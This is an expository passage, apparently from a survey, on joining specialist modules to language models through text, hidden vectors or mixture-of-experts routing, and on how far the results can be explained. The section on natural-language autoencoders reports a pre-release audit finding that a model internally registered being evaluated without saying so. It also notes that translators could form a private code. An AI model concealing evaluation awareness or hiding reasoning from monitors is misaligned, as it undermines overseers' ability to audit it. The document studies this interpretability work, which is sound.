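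Host models seem to resist wrong tool outputs better when they have evidence of their own. *ToolGate* (2026) studied vision-language models that could check a tool's output against the image. In 309 cases, the model's answer was already correct and the tool was wrong, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). *ToolGate* calls this a rough estimate because another model judged which outputs were wrong. The models and tasks also differ from those in *MemToC*, so access to the image may not fully explain the difference.

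### Correct reports that the host misreads

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists misinterpreted output as one cause of conflict between a tool and a model's own knowledge. Measuring such effects requires ruling out mistakes by the specialist. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* by replacing the specialist's output with correct outlines from existing datasets. They used the language model GPT-5.5 to write multiple-choice questions about ultrasound, X-ray, endoscopy and CT images, and kept 2,494 of them. They then gave models the relevant region along with the image.

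On the chest X-rays, a correct outline fixed 8.1% of a fine-tuned model's answers and changed 5.7% from right to wrong. Marking the extent of the same region with measuring calipers instead of a coloured overlay raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, by 14.7 points on the X-rays and lowered it by 6.0 points on images of bowel polyps. The region in the X-rays was just the lungs, in healthy and sick patients alike, so the calipers can have added little medical information. Varlamov and colleagues found a similar effect with text. Presenting the same value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result made one model 35 points less likely to repeat the value when it was wrong.

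A doctor reading such a transcript would learn what the specialist found, but not that drawing it differently would have changed the answer.

Huang and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their system produces one answer without the specialist's report and another with it, and when the two differ, a "critic" model chooses between them. This raised average accuracy over seven datasets to 83.4%, from 77.2% for the same model without the specialist. The system also records whether the report changed the answer in each case, which an ordinary transcript does not. The critic had to be trained, because an untrained one made the results worse, and it is another opaque model. On 27 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, it chose correctly 74.1% of the time.

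### Where a part becomes a tool

A language model that calls a specialist in words resembles a person using a calculator, and one can reasonably ask whether the specialist is still part of the network. If h is the step in which the host writes its request, the system computes

q = h(x), m = s(q, x), y = g(x, m)

where q is the request, m the specialist's report and y the answer. In the eye-scan system the specialist runs on every scan. Here q may be empty, in which case there is no report. Knowledge Card has versions on both sides of the line. Its specialists are close to built-in parts in the bottom-up method, where all of them run on every question, and closer to tools in the top-down method, where the host can decline help.

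Training differs as well. Ordinary training relies on slight changes in the weights having slight effects on the error, but such a change either leaves a written word as it was or replaces it with another, so there is no smooth effect to follow back through the text. Developers can instead reward good outcomes. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, did so with a host that consults a fixed set of chest X-ray models. For each case the host makes several attempts, and each attempt earns

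R = 1 − (p − y)² + R_override + R_format

where p is the host's estimated probability of the disease and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. R_override is +0.1 if the host is right when most of the specialists it consulted are wrong, and −0.1 in the reverse case. R_format is 0.1 for a properly laid-out answer. Suppose the disease is present but most specialists miss it. An attempt that ends with p = 0.8 earns 0.96 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.16, while one that follows the majority and ends with p = 0.3 earns 0.51 + 0.1 = 0.61. Training then makes the words of the first attempt more likely and those of the second less likely.

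The method improved accuracy by 7.5% on average, and the specialists' reports keep their original meaning because the specialists' weights never change. But the host has learned when to disregard those reports, and that learning is stored in its weights. If three specialists report no pneumonia and the host answers "pneumonia", the transcript may not contain the actual reason for its answer. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) trains a host in a similar way to learn which specialist is reliable for each type of question, and the same concern applies.

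Such training also makes the host depend on its particular specialists. *RadAgent* acknowledges that its host is tuned to the tools available during training and may perform worse as they change. A specialist that anyone could technically remove therefore becomes more like a built-in component.

Treating specialists as tools affects explanation mainly by making the choice of request part of the decision. Feng and colleagues found that Codex declined more information on a noticeable number of questions that it then answered wrongly. In those cases there is no report to inspect, and the transcript doesn't explain why the host went without one. An outside specialist can also change between decisions. Unless developers record which version produced each report, an auditor who reruns an old case may get a different report and a different answer.

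## Specialists connected through hidden vectors

Unlike written words, hidden vectors change smoothly as the weights change, so gradients can pass through the interface during ordinary training. Developers can therefore train the connection from examples, without choosing labels or writing prompts, but nobody can read the vectors directly.

### Speech recognisers joined with "glue"

The technique predates modern deep learning. In *Modularity and Scaling in Large Phonemic Neural Networks* (1988; journal version December 1989), Waibel, Sawai and Shikano built a larger speech recogniser out of smaller ones. One small network distinguished the consonants B, D and G, and another P, T and K. Both processed 150-millisecond stretches of speech from recordings of one man saying 5,240 Japanese words. Each network identified its own three consonants correctly more than 98% of the time.

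The simplest way to combine the two networks is to run both on every sound and take the strongest output. With six possible consonants, this identified the correct one only 60.5% of the time. Each network had learned to choose confidently among its own three sounds, and it also produced strong outputs for sounds it had not been trained on.

Waibel and colleagues then kept only the eight units (neurons) in each network's first hidden layer. They froze these 16 units and trained new upper layers on all six consonants. The training times in the table come from *Consonant Recognition by Modular Construction of Large Phonemic Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel's conference paper on the same experiments.

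| Design | Accuracy | Time to train or join |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest output of the two networks | 60.5% | none |
| One large network trained from scratch | 98.3% | 18 days |
| Frozen units with new upper layers | 98.1% | about 1 day |
| The same, with units from a voicing network | 98.4% | 1 to 2 days |
| The same, with four "glue" units instead | 98.4% | 2 days |
| The glue design after tuning all weights | 98.6% | a few more passes |

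All the designs below the first row did about equally well. The test had 1,613 sounds, so a difference of 0.3 points is about five sounds. Building in stages took between a third and half as long as training one large network, even counting the time spent training the small networks.

The vocal cords vibrate for B, D and G but not for P, T and K, and neither original network's task required detecting this difference. Waibel and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the missing information. They first added four hidden units from a third network, which they had trained to separate voiced from voiceless sounds. They then tried four untrained units, which they called "connectionist glue", and let training determine what these units represented. Both methods were equally accurate, so choosing units with a known purpose did not reduce accuracy here, while the glue units could have come to represent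 anything that helped.

A network covering 18 consonants connected its parts at a higher layer, where each unit had a specific function. The score for G depended on one unit trained to detect the group B, D and G, and another trained to pick out G within that group. A person could follow that last step. The network was right 95.0% of the time, and tuning all the weights raised this to 95.9%, but the tuning also allowed the units to drift from their original functions.

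The goal was to save computing time, not to explain decisions. Waibel argued against dividing a task among separate black boxes because this would give up a neural network's ability to weigh all the evidence together.

### How CALM joins two frozen language models

In *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024), Bansal, Samanta and colleagues joined whole language models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Their method, CALM (Composition to Augment Language Models), connects a small specialist to a larger host. Training adjusts only the connection, not the weights of either model, and uses a modest number of examples that draw on both models' abilities.

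Both models process the same text and produce one hidden vector per token at each layer. CALM takes the specialist's vectors after every fourth layer and feeds each set into a matching layer in the host, with the host layers evenly spaced. H_A denotes the specialist's vectors at one of these layers, and H_B denotes the host's vectors at the matching layer.

The two models' vectors usually differ in length, so a learned linear projection first converts the specialist's to the host's length:

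H′_A = f_proj(H_A)

Next comes cross-attention, which lets each token in the host draw on the specialist's vectors for all the tokens so far. It multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices to produce queries Q, keys K and values V:

Q = H_B W^Q, K = H′_A W^K, V = H′_A W^V

head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query. The entries of QKᵀ measure how well each host token's query matches each specialist token's key, and softmax turns each host token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The host token then receives an average of the specialist's values, weighted by these numbers. If the weights are 0.9 for one specialist token and 0.1 for another, the result is 0.9 times the first token's value plus 0.1 times the second's. Several of these attention computations, called heads, run in parallel, and a final matrix combines their results into f_cross(H′_A, H_B).

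The last step adds this result to the host's own vectors:

H_A⊕B = H_B + f_cross(H′_A, H_B)

The host's next layer receives only this sum. Suppose the host's vector for a token is (2.0, −1.0) and the connection adds (0.5, 0.3). The next layer receives (2.5, −0.7), and a developer can't tell from that vector alone how much came from the specialist. The developer can record the added term before it enters the sum, and can also inspect the attention weights, which indicate the words whose vectors the host drew on most. But the developer still can't tell from either of these what (0.5, 0.3) means.

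The addition also leaves a bypass, because H_B passes through intact. If the added term is small, the host computes nearly what it would have computed alone.

The connection is small compared with the models. If the specialist's vectors have 512 entries and the host's have 1,024, joining them at four points adds about 15 million weights. Both models receive each token the system writes, so the specialist's vectors reflect the answer so far.

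### Arithmetic with invented keys

Bansal and colleagues tested CALM on a task that neither model could do alone. They generated 25,000 keys, each a short string of characters, and gave every key a different whole number between 1 and 25,000. They trained the specialist to replace keys with their numbers, so it might rewrite K1 + K2 − K3 as 10 + 22 − 24. The host was a larger general model that could do arithmetic but had not been trained on the keys. The joined system had to calculate the value of an expression written in keys, so the correct answer in this example is 8.

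They trained the connection on expressions that used only a fifth of the keys, then tested it on other expressions drawn from the whole set.

| Task | Specialist | Host | Joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace keys with numbers | 98.1% | 0.0% | 92.9% |
| Calculate with numbers | 4.2% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Calculate with keys | 0.7% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

A router that chose one model's answer for each question would have failed on the last task, because both models nearly always get it wrong.

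The test is strong evidence that the specialist supplied knowledge the rest of the system lacked. The host's weights never changed, and the connection was trained on only a fifth of the keys. Only the specialist's weights contained the numbers for the other keys, so the system could not have calculated reliably with those numbers without some information about them from the specialist.

It is harder to establish what the specialist supplied. The joined system got 84.3% of calculations right, while the host got only 73.7% right when it received the numbers directly. Getting the numbers from a specialist that sometimes makes mistakes should not have raised the score, so the connection must have done more than pass them to the host for its usual arithmetic. Perhaps the vectors represented the numbers in a form that suited the host better than digits, or perhaps the new weights learned part of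 the calculation. Bansal and colleagues describe the connection's training examples in two ways, as replacing keys with numbers and as calculating with keys, which makes it harder to choose between these explanations.

A developer can therefore say that the system got its knowledge of a key from the specialist, but cannot quote what the specialist sent to the host, because it sent vectors from several of its intermediate layers, altered by a learned projection. The specialist can write out its own answer, such as "10 + 22 − 24", but this only shows what it can produce alone.

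### How much the specialist contributes on real subjects

It is also harder to tell where the knowledge came from when the host already has some ability in the subject. Bansal and colleagues also tried one specialist trained on computer code and another trained on languages with little written material online. To check whether the specialists mattered, they replaced each with the same small model before its special training, and then with a network of random weights. They also gave the host an equal number of new weights, trained on the same examples, without a second model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

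| System | Completing code | Writing code from a description | Maths in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 16.4% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Joined to the specialist | 22.5% | 32.2% | 21.4% |
| Joined to the unspecialised small model | 20.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Joined to a random network | 20.1% | 27.0% | 17.8% |
| New weights in the host only | 18.3% | 28.7% | 20.9% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the specialist and not from the added weights. The figures support this for writing code from a description, where only the specialist produced a clear gain. But for completing code, a random network provided 3.7 of the 6.1 points gained, so the new weights and their training examples may account for more than half of the improvement. On the maths problems, adding weights to the host provided 2.3 of the 2.8 points gained.

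The evidence that the specialist helps is stronger for translation into English. The host joined to the specialist did better than the host alone on 175 of 192 languages, compared with 115 when it was joined to the unspecialised model and 43 when it was joined to the random network. The grounds for crediting the specialist with a correct answer are therefore good on some tasks and weak on others, even though the specialist runs on every input in all of them.

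The maths results also show why the specialist's own answers are a poor guide to the information it passes to the host. The language specialist solved only 4.5% of the problems alone, yet connecting it raised the host's score. It presumably helped with understanding the questions, which its wrong answers would not have revealed. In one of the examples that Bansal and colleagues selected from the code experiments, the specialist alone described a function as "Positions of specified instruments", the host alone wrote "Get all positions", and the joined system produced the correct "Returns a list of positions", which neither model had produced alone.

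Keeping the host frozen can protect its existing skills. When Bansal and colleagues instead trained the host extensively on code, it solved 43.0% of problems that required writing code from a description, far more than the joined system. But its score for explaining Python code in words fell from 30.4 to 18.9, while the joined system scored 30.5.

### A network trained to run algorithms

CALM's specialists are language models, so it is also unclear how they compute their vectors. A specialist trained to imitate a known procedure might be easier to understand. In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) built TransNAR by connecting a language model with 70 million weights to a network trained to carry out 30 standard algorithms, such as sorting a list.

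The specialist is a graph neural network. It represents a problem as a set of nodes, for example one for each number in a list, and gives each node u a hidden vector g_u. In simplified form, each step updates every vector by the rule

g_u(next) = φ(g_u, max_v ψ(g_u, g_v))

The learned function ψ compares node u with each node v. The max keeps the largest value in each vector entry across these results, and a second learned function, φ, combines the resulting vector with node u's current vector. The network uses the same two functions at every step, much as an algorithm repeats one operation until it finishes.

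Bounsi and colleagues froze this network because further training would have damaged its ability to handle unfamiliar inputs. The language model uses cross-attention to get information from the node vectors and writes the answer as text. For example, given the list 0.561, 0.081, 0.892, 0.565, it should write the numbers in ascending order.

The system was trained on problems of every size from 4 to 8 and of size 12, then tested on sizes 10, 12 and 14. On the sizes it had not trained on, it scored over 20 percentage points higher than the language model alone in several families of algorithms. The score is the percentage of elements in the answer that are correct, but an answer with the wrong number of elements scores zero. The language model alone often made that mistake, so some of the gain came from writing answers of the right length.

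The hybrid did not beat the language model on four tasks that involve searching for a position in a list, including binary search and finding the smallest number. Bounsi and colleagues suggest that the system may not generalise to positions beyond those in its training, or that the cross-attention may have decoded the specialist's vectors poorly. If the second explanation is right, the specialist could have found the correct position without the host being able to use it. A person could check this directly if the specialist sent a readable message instead of vectors.

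The specialist is trained to imitate a known algorithm, but this doesn't show whether it followed that algorithm on a particular input. TransNAR also needs every problem as a graph as well as text, which limits it to problems that someone has already formalized. For many of these, a conventional program could run the exact algorithm and record each step. Bounsi and colleagues propose training an ordinary language model to reproduce the hybrid's behaviour. That model wouldn't need graphs, but it would no longer contain a separate specialist to which a result could be attributed.

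### Rules written into the weights

If developers know the rule exactly, they can set a network's weights directly instead of training it. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call such networks compiled neural networks because software converts a short program into weights.

The program uses three operations that correspond to parts of a standard language model. "Select" chooses which positions in the input to combine, "aggregate" combines their values, and "zipmap" applies a function to each position. To determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, the network selects every position, adds up the digits, and outputs 1 if the total is odd or 0 if it is even. For the input 1 0, the total is 1, so the output is 1. A person can read the program to see what the network computes and why.

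Weng and colleagues connected such networks to a language model at the point where it picks the next token. The language model gives each possible token a value between 0 and 1, in a list H_L. The compiled network produces a second list, H_C, with a 1 for its chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The system joins the lists and picks the token with the highest value:

next token = argmax [H_L, βH_C]

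The switch β is 1 when the text requires one of the compiled rules and 0 otherwise. When β is 1, the compiled network's choice overrides the language model's. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a language model calculates 364,425 − 216,582 as 148,843, while the compiled subtraction network gives the correct answer, 147,843.

The compiled network's message is a single token, which makes this design much more readable than CALM or TransNAR. Weng and colleagues also found that the compiled networks stayed highly accurate on numbers of 1 to 40 digits. A language model fine-tuned on numbers of 10 to 20 digits did worse on both shorter and longer ones.

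A person still has to trust the language model to set up the right calculation, since subtracting the wrong numbers correctly still gives a wrong answer. The rule can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues had a language model write 20 candidate programs for each new task and kept those that passed a set of examples, so a program could pass and still fail on other inputs. The main limitation is that someone must be able to state the rule, which people can do for subtraction but not for recognising fluid in an eye scan.

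### Reading the vectors with probes

When no one wrote the rules in advance, researchers have to interpret the vectors after training. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that tests a hidden vector for one chosen concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of three neurons. Researchers run the network on many texts about cats and average the resulting vectors, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35). They can then score any new vector h by how far it points in that direction:

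score = 0.8h₁ + 0h₂ + 0.35h₃

The vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.70, which suggests that it represents something about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08.

In CALM's arithmetic test, a developer could train a probe to recover each key's number from the vectors that the connection adds to the host. If the probe worked on new keys, the vectors would contain the numbers, but the host might have relied on other information in them. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments with concept bottlenecks showed that a trained network can easily extract information that nobody deliberately put into its input, and so can a probe.

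A probe also detects only what its designer thought to look for, and it usually needs labelled examples. Koh and colleagues fitted formulas to an end-to-end network's hidden vectors. These formulas were in effect probes, and they predicted concepts less accurately than a bottleneck did.

Some newer methods avoid labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched language models for individual neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

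Individual neurons may also be easier to interpret than researchers once thought. *I Can See Everything* discusses an estimate by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one language model with 32 billion weights have a single main function. The article describes the work as important but in some ways overstated. Even if the estimate holds up, CALM's messages wouldn't be immediately readable, because each entry in a message mixes contributions from many neurons.

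Another method, the Jacobian lens, uses a model's later layers to identify the concepts it represents at an intermediate layer. It averages, over many examples, how small changes at that layer affect later results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar hidden vectors and discards the groups that give poor readings. In work they present as preliminary, this version was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate values that a model used in its reasoning. One would look for the same kind of value in the arithmetic test.

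### Translating vectors into text

A person who doesn't know what to look for would be better served by a description in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to produce one. The first, V, turns a hidden vector h into text t, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone:

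t = V(h), ĥ = R(t)

Training rewards both models for making ĥ close to h. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, because text that captures more of the vector's information allows a better reconstruction.

The translations became more informative during training on three of Anthropic's Claude models, and they helped in a pre-release safety audit of one of them, Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests, they indicated that the model had internally registered that it was being evaluated, although this didn't appear in its written output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported such findings with other methods.

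However, the training doesn't directly reward accurate or even readable descriptions. V and R learn together, like the two halves of a joint concept bottleneck, so they could in principle develop a private code in which a word's choice or position carries information that its ordinary meaning does not. A good reconstruction would then not guarantee that a person had understood the vector.

The translations are also noisy. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, the translations suggested awareness of being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, but the rate was also 4% in ordinary use. Such a tool can reveal a pattern over many cases, but a single translation is weak evidence about any one decision.

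In a system like CALM, a developer could translate the host's vector into text before and after the addition, then compare the two texts to estimate what the specialist contributed. The developer would need to test this method on cases with known answers, such as the invented keys, because a translator trained on the host's ordinary vectors might mistranslate the combined ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team once focused mainly on explaining networks completely, by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's interpretability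 team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Developers who connect specialists through hidden vectors should therefore not count on soon having a complete method of reading those vectors.

Lindsey also says partial methods are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As more of a host's reasoning takes place in hidden vectors, a transcript will leave out more of it, even if the specialist's own report is in plain words.

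## Separately trained domain experts inside a language model

CALM runs the specialist as a second complete network beside the host. Developers can also take specialists apart and put their weights inside a single language model as parallel blocks that share the rest of the network, usually in a design called a mixture of experts. Its router produces a record of which blocks processed each token, but that record doesn't necessarily explain the model's decision. For example, it can show that the medical expert processed a medical question without showing that this expert determined the answer.

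### The mixture-of-experts layer

Each layer of an ordinary language model has two main blocks. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's hidden vector separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward block with several, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues used such layers with up to 137 billion weights, but only a small share were active for any one token.

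The router is a matrix W with one row per expert. It gives each expert a score for the token's hidden vector x, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into weights with softmax, as CALM's attention does:

s = Wx, gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum covers only the selected experts. The others have a weight of zero and do not run. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is the weighted sum

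y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Suppose a layer has three experts (medical, general and code), the router selects two of them for each token, and hidden vectors have only two entries. The calculation for the token "insulin" might run as follows.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.0 | 0.73 | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.15, −0.07) |
| General | 1.0 | 0.27 | (1.0, 2.0) | (0.27, 0.54) |
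| Code | −1.0 | 0 | does not run | – |
| Layer output | | | | (0.42, 0.47) |

The medical expert has almost three times the general expert's weight, but the general expert contributes more than three times as much to the result because its output is larger. Routing weights alone therefore don't measure influence, so *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the routing weight with the size of what each neuron in an expert adds to the output.

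Developers normally train the router and all the experts together. Without correction, the router tends to send most inputs to a few experts, because the experts it selects most often learn fastest and then score even higher. Developers counter this with load balancing, which penalises uneven use. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that the routing to each expert in such a model reflects many unrelated fine-grained features. Training the experts separately can give each one a subject from the start.

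### Branch-Train-MiX

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They trained the copies separately, one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then built a new model that, at each layer, uses the three copies' feed-forward blocks as experts and the original model's block as a generalist. They averaged the four models' remaining weights, including the attention layers, because they assumed these were less specialised.

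The router had no counterpart in the copies, so it started untrained. The researchers then trained the whole model, including the experts, on all the data sources together for another 80 billion tokens, with two experts active per token. In shorter runs, freezing the experts during this last stage made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests that the experts had already learned their subjects during separate training. Developers can therefore freeze the experts to keep them from drifting from their specialties, with little loss of accuracy.

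The experts' names only roughly describe their abilities. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a programming test from 12.8 to 25.0. Training on code lowered its score on trivia questions from 58.5 to 29.9.

The experts' names also did not reliably predict which expert the router would use. Competition mathematics relied more on the Math expert, but tokens from grade-school word problems went mostly to the Code expert and the generalist. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest that such problems need common sense and basic arithmetic more than advanced mathematics.

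Without load balancing, a training setting meant to even out the experts' use, the model relied heavily on the Math expert for every kind of task and hardly used the Code expert. Adding load balancing made the Code expert dominant in both mathematics and code. The setting can therefore change which expert seems responsible for an answer. In the shorter runs, it also raised the programming score from 19.5 to 27.4 and lowered the grade-school mathematics score from 34.6 to 29.8.

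### FlexOlmo

The last stage of Branch-Train-MiX needs everyone's data in one place, so a hospital that can't release its records can't use it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. It starts with a seven-billion-weight model trained on public web text. Each data owner turns every feed-forward block in this model into a pair of identical experts. The owner then trains one expert in each pair on private data and freezes the other, along with the attention layers and everything else from the public model.

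Each owner's expert learns to work with the same frozen public expert, so the experts can be combined later even though they were never trained together. The model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

Each owner also trains one row r of the router's matrix, the row for its own expert. The row starts as the average of vectors that a separate model assigns to sample documents from the owner's data, and the owner then adjusts it while training the expert. When the experts are joined, their rows are stacked to form the matrix.

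During training, the router compares each expert only with the public one, never with another owner's. To keep experts from claiming too many tokens, Shi and colleagues gave each a negative bias b, so that it beats the public expert only if

rᵢ·x + bᵢ > r_pub·x

For example, if a news expert scores 2.1 and has a bias of −0.5, its adjusted score of 1.6 loses to a public expert's 1.8. The developers can also tune the finished router on public documents that resemble the private ones. This tuning raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

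A data owner can withdraw by having the developers delete the owner's expert and its router row. The remaining experts were never trained on that owner's data, and the shared layers were never trained on any private data. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news articles and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. They used data sets such as news articles and Reddit posts as stand-ins for private data.

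Sharing an expert can reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues prompted models with the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents. The model trained on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.7% for the joined model and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on them.

### Instruction and reinforcement training

After a chatbot has learned from text, developers train it on examples of instructions and good responses. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for answers that pass a program's check. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended separate training to these stages with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). The team started with a finished seven-billion-weight chat model and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, training each beside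 a frozen "anchor" expert that preserved the original model's abilities.

Freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, no longer worked. Tool use relies on special tokens that were new to the model. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on that skill, barely above the 19.6 of a model without tool training. Unfreezing the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back raised the score to 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward did not improve while the shared layers stayed frozen.

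Morrison and colleagues therefore unfroze more of the network at each stage of training. While an expert learned from text on its subject, only its own weights and the router changed. During instruction training, the layers that convert tokens changed too, and during reinforcement learning, all the shared layers changed. Only the mathematics and code experts went through all three stages, while the tool use and safety experts had only instruction training.

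This leaves each expert with its own version of the shared layers, so the researchers averaged the versions that had diverged. They then froze everything except the router, which they trained on 5% of the instruction examples from all subjects. A developer can later replace one expert and retrain only the router. Replacing the code expert with a newer one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed the average for every other skill by less than two points.

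Training an expert on one subject alone damaged the model's other abilities, so Morrison and colleagues mixed general instruction examples into each expert's data. This raised the safety score of the model with the mathematics expert from 43.2 to 72.7. That expert evidently also learned a good deal about refusing harmful requests, so its name describes only part of what it learned.

### Accuracy compared with joint training

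The table gives average benchmark scores for the three methods. Each row uses different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the jointly trained mixtures, the experts start out identical and are trained together on all the data.

| Method | Starting model | Single model, further trained | Jointly trained mixture | Separately trained experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | 40.7 | 44.5 | 46.3 (same data), 47.3 (similar computation) | 47.9 |
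| FlexOlmo, four experts | 36.9 | – | 51.5 (same data), 46.3 (same computation) | 47.8 |
| BAR, five experts | 31.3 | 47.8 or 50.5 | – | 49.1 |

The higher single-model score in the last row comes from repeating both the training on subject texts and the later stages, which requires access to an early version of the model. FlexOlmo scores lower than the joint mixture with the same data, but that mixture needed about twice as much computation to train.

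Giving experts separate subjects therefore reduces accuracy only a little, and sometimes not at all. The comparisons with single models somewhat favor the combined experts, though, because several experts run on each token. In another test, Shi and colleagues compared a three-expert FlexOlmo with OLMo 2 7B, a single model built from the same starting point with equal training computation. FlexOlmo scored 52.8 and the single model 49.8, but FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

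### What the routing record contains

The full FlexOlmo has eight experts and 32 layers, with four experts active in each layer. The router therefore makes 128 selections per token, each with its own weight. A 300-token answer involves 38,400 selections, so a person can only read a summary of them. In Shi and colleagues' summaries, text about a subject tends to activate that subject's expert, such as the Math expert for mathematics. The public expert is also active much of the time, and the combination of experts changes from layer to layer.

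The routing weights are the actual numbers used in the calculation, unlike a host's written account of how it used a specialist's report. But each expert's output is a hidden vector, so a reader can tell from the weights which expert contributed but not what it contributed.

One of the example answers from Branch-Train-MiX wrongly names Max Planck as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, which went to Wilhelm Röntgen. The router sends knowledge questions like this mostly to the Wikipedia expert, but knowing that would not help explain why the model produced the wrong name, because a correct answer could have been routed in much the same way.

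In one earlier design, the weights themselves have a definite meaning. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, trained a model with an expert for each of eight kinds of text, including medical papers, court opinions and product reviews. During training, each document went to the expert for its own collection, so no router had to learn anything. For new text, they calculated the weights with Bayes' rule:

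gⱼ = p(text so far | expert j) · p(j) / Σᵢ p(text so far | expert i) · p(i)

Here p(j) is the probability of collection j before the model processes the text. If two experts start out equally likely and the medical one gives the text three times the probability that the news one does, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. For research papers about COVID-19, the weights were spread over the medical expert and two news experts, which makes sense for a subject constantly in the news. In this design, a reader can understand why the medical expert had a high weight, but not how it affected the next word.

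### Removing an expert

A developer can learn more by deleting an expert and running the model again. Gururangan and colleagues did this for each of the eight experts and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among at each step. On medical papers, perplexity was 12.4 with all the experts and 18.6 without the medical one. A model trained with old books in place of medical papers scored 21.9.

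Removing the expert therefore erased most, but apparently not all, of what the model had gained from the medical papers. The attention layers had trained on every collection, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the expert's subject. FlexOlmo can offer a stronger guarantee because its shared layers never trained on private data, but Branch-Train-MiX and BAR cannot because they average shared layers that had trained on the experts' subjects.

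Removal also measures something different from an expert's contribution, because the router redistributes the missing weight. If a developer deletes the medical expert in the "insulin" example, the router selects the general and code experts instead, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the code expert's output is (0.5, 0.5). The layer's output becomes

0.88 × (1.0, 2.0) + 0.12 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.94, 1.82)

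The medical expert had added only (0.15, −0.07), yet deleting it changes the output by (0.52, 1.35), a vector almost nine times as long. Most of this change comes from the general expert's larger weight. An expert that supplied most of the original result can also seem unimportant when deleted, if its replacement produces nearly the same output. Each change in output also alters the input to later layers, where the router may then select different experts.

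### "The medical expert decided"

Suppose a hospital's model recommends a dose, and the routing record shows that the medical expert had the highest weight for most tokens. Saying that the medical expert chose the dose would imply that it could have recommended it more or less on its own.

Morrison and colleagues tested how well BAR works with fewer experts active at once, and adjusted the router's training to match. The table gives the scores for mathematics and for all skills together.

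| Active experts per token | Mathematics | All skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.1 |

With one expert per token, the model scored below 23.6 on mathematics, the score of the chat model it was built from, so the expert that the router ranks first can't produce the full model's answers by itself. But a model with only the mathematics and anchor experts scored 55.8, so two experts are enough if they are the right two. The router probably ranks the mathematics expert too low when it has to choose two out of five. When all five run, that expert contributes even if its weight is modest, but a record of the top-ranked experts could easily leave it out.

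Some designs require experts on different subjects to work together. *DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split each of four specialist models into smaller experts, joined them, and trained the result on another 500 billion tokens. For every token, the router must select two experts from different specialist models. This rule raised scores on two programming and two mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.3 points. With a small base model, the system averaged 54.3, compared with 50.8 for Branch-Train-MiX.

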